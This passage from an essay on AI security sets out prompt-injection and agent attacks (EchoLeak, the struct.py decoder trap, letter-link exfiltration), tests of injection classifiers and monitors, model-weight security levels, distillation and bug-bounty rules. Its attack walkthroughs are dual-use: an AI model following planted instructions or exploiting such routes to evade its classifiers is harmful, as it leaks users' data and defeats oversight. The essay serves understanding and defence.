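This flaw is old in one sense, since the telephone network in Schneier's comparison also responded to anything that sounded like a control signal. But a model has learned to identify the speaker from the text itself, in which the tags are only one clue among many.

### The confusable deputy

David C at the NCSC suggests that developers treat prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem rather than as code injection. In a confused-deputy problem, someone who lacks certain privileges tricks a program that has them into using them on that person's behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so they can only reduce the risk and should plan for what remains. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

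He takes one rule from a conversation between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that reads strangers' email would then have no tools that a stranger shouldn't use. He also recommends distrusting any product that claims to stop prompt injection and logging failed tool requests, since attackers usually need several tries. SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches, and he fears that companies will go through the same with AI.

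Willison also regards prompt injection as a distinct and unsolved class of attack, and two cases he described in July 2026 show why. Ayush Paul found that Claude's web tool, which could open only approved addresses, would also follow links on pages it had already opened. A malicious site could include a link for each letter of the alphabet and get Claude to spell out the user's name by clicking them. Anthropic closed the hole by no longer letting the tool follow those links. Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document that made Microsoft's Copilot copy them into new documents, spreading the attack. Microsoft had 144 days to respond, and Willison reported no mitigation for the full class.

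Anthropic could fix the first problem because it was in a written rule. Microsoft's problem was harder to fix because Copilot needs to read documents and write new ones. Yet Willison's advice, like David C's, is conventional. He recommends restricting what agents can reach and running them in a sandbox.

### Models that resist

The claim that models can't resist injection looked stronger in 2025 than it does now. In the first half of 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his OpenClaw assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and every attempt failed. Willison took this as a sign that the labs' training was working, but he still wouldn't trust such a system with anything irreversible. In June, *BrokenClaw Part 7*, by the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet (2026), reported that an OpenClaw assistant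 using the newer Opus 4.8 reliably gave an attacker control of the computer when asked to summarise an email, though the attack needed "a few tricks".

The best results come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a learned classifier, rather than the user, checks each action the coding agent proposes. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a similar reviewer, 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded. Without the classifier, attacks on Anthropic's models still succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

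The classifier did better on another test. Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command among the routine ones they had to approve. The testers caught it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier in auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. In this test, a learned safeguard outperformed the conventional one of asking the user.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is impressive, but it falls short of the standards in Evans's comparison. If the attempts were independent, an attacker with a true success rate of one in 240, or about 2⁻⁸, would have a 5 per cent chance of failing all 720 times. Ruling out a rate of 2⁻²⁰ with the same confidence would take about three million consecutive failures. The attempts weren't independent, though, because they repeated 72 scenarios. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, rather than adapting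 them to the models under test.

### An attack without an injection

In late August 2026, Johann Rehberger showed another way to attack an AI agent. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he asked Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to summarise a web page. The site blocked the agent's usual reading tool, so the agent tried another and received an archive of encoded records with a program for decoding them. Claude refused to run the program and wrote its own decoder.

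Rehberger had planned for this. Claude's decoder used a standard Python component, which loads another called `struct`. Python looks for components in the current folder first, and the archive had put a malicious file named `struct.py` there, so the decoder loaded that file and ran the attacker's code. Rehberger tried three versions five times each and succeeded in 60 to 80 per cent of runs. By his account, Anthropic replied that auto mode was a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee".

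Critics objected that the attack described in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) wasn't prompt injection. Willison agreed after a reader pointed out that Claude never followed a malicious instruction from the website, and he called it a confused environment attack instead. The `struct.py` trick is decades old, and a sandbox would limit the damage. But the attack also depended on predicting that Claude would refuse one program and write another, a behavior it learned in training.

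The objection means that Rehberger's result doesn't contradict the 720 failures, which came from a test of whether models obey planted instructions. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* is a more direct challenge. It describes how prompt injections scattered through a software library's source code made Claude Code in auto mode run an attacker's code when a user asked it to check the library's security. The affected models included Sonnet 5, one of the three with a perfect score in Anthropic's test.

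### What fixed tests miss

A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to the defence it is used to test. Jain, Hartmann and Li measured the difference in *Adaptive Adversaries* by letting an attacking model see each reply and try again. Across 21 scenarios, the attack success rate was at most 1 per cent on the first attempt and between 8.3 and 19.0 per cent after fifteen rounds. An average could also hide a serious weakness. Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate, but in one scenario attacks succeeded against it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for its rivals.

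A large collection of attacks may contain few different ideas. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a November study in which researchers trained copies of a small model on attacks from two automated tools. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, yet the model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. In the worst case, new attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. The sample is small, and the researchers chose tasks they knew to be weak spots, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four tests. They suspect that the tools kept rewording the same few tricks.

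They then built a tool that rewards new techniques. Stock attacks succeeded against the resulting models less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average, but attackers who could rewrite their injections about 250 times still exploited up to 10 per cent of the weak spots.

A low score can also reflect a weak attacker. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), the same two tools found no successful attacks against the leading models, although OpenAI had reported success with an internal attacking model called GPT-Red. Resistance is also uneven. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark covering 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, found that a substantial fraction of attacks still worked and that more capable models weren't necessarily more robust.

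These results don't show that the flaw is permanent. David C says only that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Ye and colleagues, in a summary quoted by Willison, predict endless patching unless models learn to recognise who is speaking. Nobody has proved that models can't learn this, but a developer who wants to rely on that ability today has only test results as evidence, and those depend on how hard the testers tried.

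## What the answer changes for model weights, vulnerability reports and institutions

A company can protect its model's weights even if it can't guarantee how the model will behave. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. Protecting files is a familiar security task, so the ordinary-security view mostly works for weights.

### Guarding the weights

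*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, including government security officials and senior staff at AI companies. The list runs from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribery and military takeover, and RAND expected most security experts to recognise most of it. Only five entries are specific to AI: flaws in machine-learning software, tampering with that software's supply chain, prompts that make a system run code, reconstruction of a model from its answers, and distillation. The count slightly overstates the case for the ordinary-security view, because RAND left out data poisoning and most prompt injection as unlikely steps in a theft.

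RAND also defined five security levels (SLs) by the attacker that each should stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, least privilege, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
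| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

Almost everything in the first two levels would suit any company with secrets, and the experts largely agreed on it. They disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states.

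Model weights can take up terabytes, so a company can slow theft by capping the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them. At one megabyte per second, copying a single terabyte would take more than eleven days. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, but others said they would hinder legitimate work without stopping thieves.

### The highest level and the state

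RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies, released a first draft of a standard for SL5. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. It has a conventional format, listing what SL5 would add to or change in the existing catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

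Some of those additions don't exist yet. The weights would sit on a network with no outside connections, in buildings that meet the US government's rules for rooms where it handles intelligence secrets. AI chips would decrypt the weights only internally, so an intruder who controlled the surrounding computer couldn't read them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs aren't meant to resist physical attack. New chips and buildings take years, so the task force wants companies to start now to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

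Most of this is ordinary security at the level a spy agency would want. The exception is the training data, which has to enter the isolated network from outside and may be poisoned. Thiergart and colleagues require automated screening and human review, but say reliably detecting poisoned data is an unsolved research problem.

One argument for state help is that some security measures aren't available to private companies. An employer can interview an applicant's references but can't run a government security clearance, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting will ever be enough. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top security level. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that laboratory security is a national security responsibility and shouldn't be left as a business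 decision. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further, proposing that the government set hazard levels and that independent examiners work inside the companies.

Competition is another reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for the whole industry once models reach certain dangerous abilities, but Anthropic won't commit to it alone. It argues that if careful developers stop to strengthen their protections, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic had previously promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The argument is reasonable, but it means no developer has to pay for SL4 until someone requires it of all of them.

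But governments lose secrets too, and RAND's own examples of serious breaches include some at US intelligence agencies. A state that guards the weights also gains influence over who uses them. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson opposed merging the laboratories into one government-backed project, mainly because it would concentrate power, and they weren't sure it would improve security. Their argument applies much less to government help with vetting or warnings about foreign hackers, which would leave the companies separate and in charge.

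### Where the laboratories stood in 2026

In mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures. Anthropic, for example, let only approved programs run and limited outgoing data, though it enforced that limit through the network, while SL4 requires enforcing it in hardware. An earlier blog post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found Google DeepMind's statement that it had reached SL2 credible.

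On 4 December the Financial Times reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, and notes that Reuters couldn't verify the story. But Anthropic had already said in its August risk report that its safeguards didn't cover sophisticated insiders, or states using chains of previously unknown flaws. The dispute is therefore about how well the companies can resist criminals, since nobody involved claims that they could reliably keep out a determined state.

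People can also misuse a model without taking its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key. Nobody took any weights, but the key let the contractors use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Mythos Preview was available through the same route for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology.

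### Copying a model by asking it questions

In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of questions, records the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. This requires no intrusion, and isolating the network doesn't prevent it, because a model that customers can use has to send its answers out.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, includes a case involving its most powerful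 classes of model, Fable and Mythos. WDBO quotes Anthropic as calling the case "an industrial-scale, covert campaign".

It is less clear whether this is theft. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, puts the word "attack" in quotation marks. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the copier sees only answers that any customer could see. The offence is using false accounts and breaking the terms of service. Someone who steals the weights can run the original model immediately, but the copier still needs a model to train and the computing power to train it.

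RAND's SL3 includes a limit on how many queries one account can make, but someone training a copy of the model on its answers can stay under the limit by using thousands of accounts. Finding those accounts is fraud detection, which banks and online shops have done for decades. The unfamiliar part is telling the copier's queries from those of a customer who asks a lot.

Know-how is also hard to keep secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to obtain the techniques behind a model and notes that people can pass on some techniques in a brief conversation.

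### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

Software companies run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Each programme's rules show what the company regards as a flaw it can fix. The table gives the main AI rules that four companies published in 2025 and early 2026.

| Company | Pays for | Excludes or handles elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Injections that change a victim's account or leak their data | Jailbreaks and other content problems, which go to feedback tools in the product |
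| Microsoft | Copilot injections that expose another user's data or act on that user's behalf | Injections that affect only the person who typed them; harmful content, which has its own reporting channel |
| OpenAI | Conventional flaws and, since March 2026, injections that reliably hijack someone else's agent | Ordinary jailbreaks, apart from occasional contests on subjects such as biological weapons |
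| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards across many forbidden questions | Conventional flaws, which go through a separate disclosure programme |

When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it explained that safety problems in models "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google similarly explained that its staff look for trends in content problems across many reports, and that its feedback tools record details they need, such as the model version and the conversation.

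Google, Microsoft and OpenAI judge vulnerability reports mainly by whether the attack harms someone other than the attacker. This test is close to Willison's distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection. Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks because it relies on its filters to keep the public from getting help with weapons, so a jailbreak that reliably beats them defeats a security control. Anthropic also aims to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined.

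OpenAI's 2026 rules accept a report of a hijack only if the hijack works at least half the time. A conventional exploit usually works whenever the conditions are right, so a company can confirm a report by repeating it. An attack on a model may work only some of the time, so the company has to choose a minimum success rate. A threshold of half makes reports easier for staff to check, but a hijack that works one time in ten would still be useful to a criminal who can send a million emails.

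### EchoLeak and what a patch repairs

Once a company accepts that something is a vulnerability, it can enter it in the CVE system, a public register that gives each known flaw a number. CVE-2025-32711, better known as EchoLeak, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It let an outsider steal company data by sending an email that the victim never had to open.

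The attacker wrote the email as though its instructions were for the human recipient, which got it past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and put the most sensitive information available to it into the address of an image. Copilot normally removed outside links, but it missed one way of writing them. When the browser tried to load the image, it was supposed to contact only approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that would pass the request on to the attacker.

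The CVE record for EchoLeak names the product, describes the flaw as a form of command injection and rates it critical. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that nobody had been harmed. Vulnerability reporting worked much as it does for any online service because EchoLeak was a complete attack path through one product, with links and permissions that engineers could close.

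The record has no good place for the underlying weakness, that Copilot could treat a stranger's email as an instruction. This weakness has no affected or fixed version, and it exists in other companies' products too. In December 2026 the news site that carried Faisal's article reported that Microsoft had patched three more Copilot flaws, called ReLeak, that could let an attacker steal data through an unread email. A CVE number can track each such flaw, but a customer who sees that all of them are patched still can't conclude that the model has become hard to fool.

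### How the standards bodies adapted

The organisations that classify attacks have mostly extended their existing work. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its list of the ten most serious web application risks, published a similar list for language-model applications in 2023. The 2025 edition takes several items from ordinary security, including supply-chain flaws, leaks of sensitive information and the rule that a program should check its input before acting on it, which now covers output from the model. "Excessive agency", giving a model more tools or freedom than it needs, is largely a new name for violating least privilege. Prompt injection, which tops the list, and the poisoning of training data needed their own entries. OWASP's separate list for agents, published in December 2025, keeps familiar problems such as abuse of privileges and adds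 hijacked goals, poisoned memories and rogue agents.

MITRE, a US non-profit, runs ATT&CK, a catalogue of what real intruders do, arranged by their goal at each stage. Its AI counterpart, ATLAS, keeps this arrangement and many of the stages, including reconnaissance and data theft. MITRE had to add a stage for gaining access to a model and another for preparing an attack on it, for example by training a substitute model to practise on. A security team that already plans with ATT&CK can therefore read ATLAS without learning a new system.

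NIST's 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, bears more directly on the dispute over jailbreaks. Security engineers traditionally sort harms into losses of confidentiality (someone reads what they shouldn't), integrity (someone alters what they shouldn't) and availability (someone stops a service from working). NIST keeps versions of all three and, for generative AI, adds misuse, in which an attacker gets round the restrictions a model's owner has placed on its outputs. A successful jailbreak may neither leak data nor disrupt the service, so it would have no obvious place in the traditional categories.

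Google's 2023 Secure AI Framework begins by extending existing protections to AI systems and including AI in normal threat detection. Its additions include feedback loops in which staff attack a model, then retrain it or adjust its defences. In 2025 Google added three rules for agents, all familiar to administrators of ordinary computer accounts. Each agent must have a known human controller, limited powers and actions that people can observe.

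### Conferences, companies and government institutes

Researchers have built some separate institutions, such as the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), a venue for academic work on these attacks first held in 2023. Hackers instead added an AI Village to DEF CON, a long-running security conference. In 2024 the village invited people to report flaws in OLMo, an open language model, and 495 took part. The model's makers paid for reports that showed a need to change its documentation. They therefore had something definite to correct even when they couldn't repair the model, though corrected documentation protects only people who read it.

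Established security firms have been buying AI security companies. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI the following year. In September 2025, trade news reported that Check Point was buying Lakera, CrowdStrike was buying Pangea, F5 was buying CalypsoAI for $180 million, and Cato Networks had bought Aim Security, the firm that found EchoLeak. The purchases suggest that customers want AI protection from the companies that already sell them firewalls, and that those companies found it easier to buy the expertise than to develop it from what they had.

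Governments have renamed their institutions for reasons that have little to do with the technical dispute. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said its work wouldn't change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected to the explicit exclusion of bias. The word "security" suggests an attacker, but a system that wrongly refuses people benefits can do serious harm without one. The institute's work still extends beyond attackers. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

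The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its name without adding "security". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security" and that the new standards would not hold innovators back. Yet his department told the centre to prioritise demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, much the same list as the British one.
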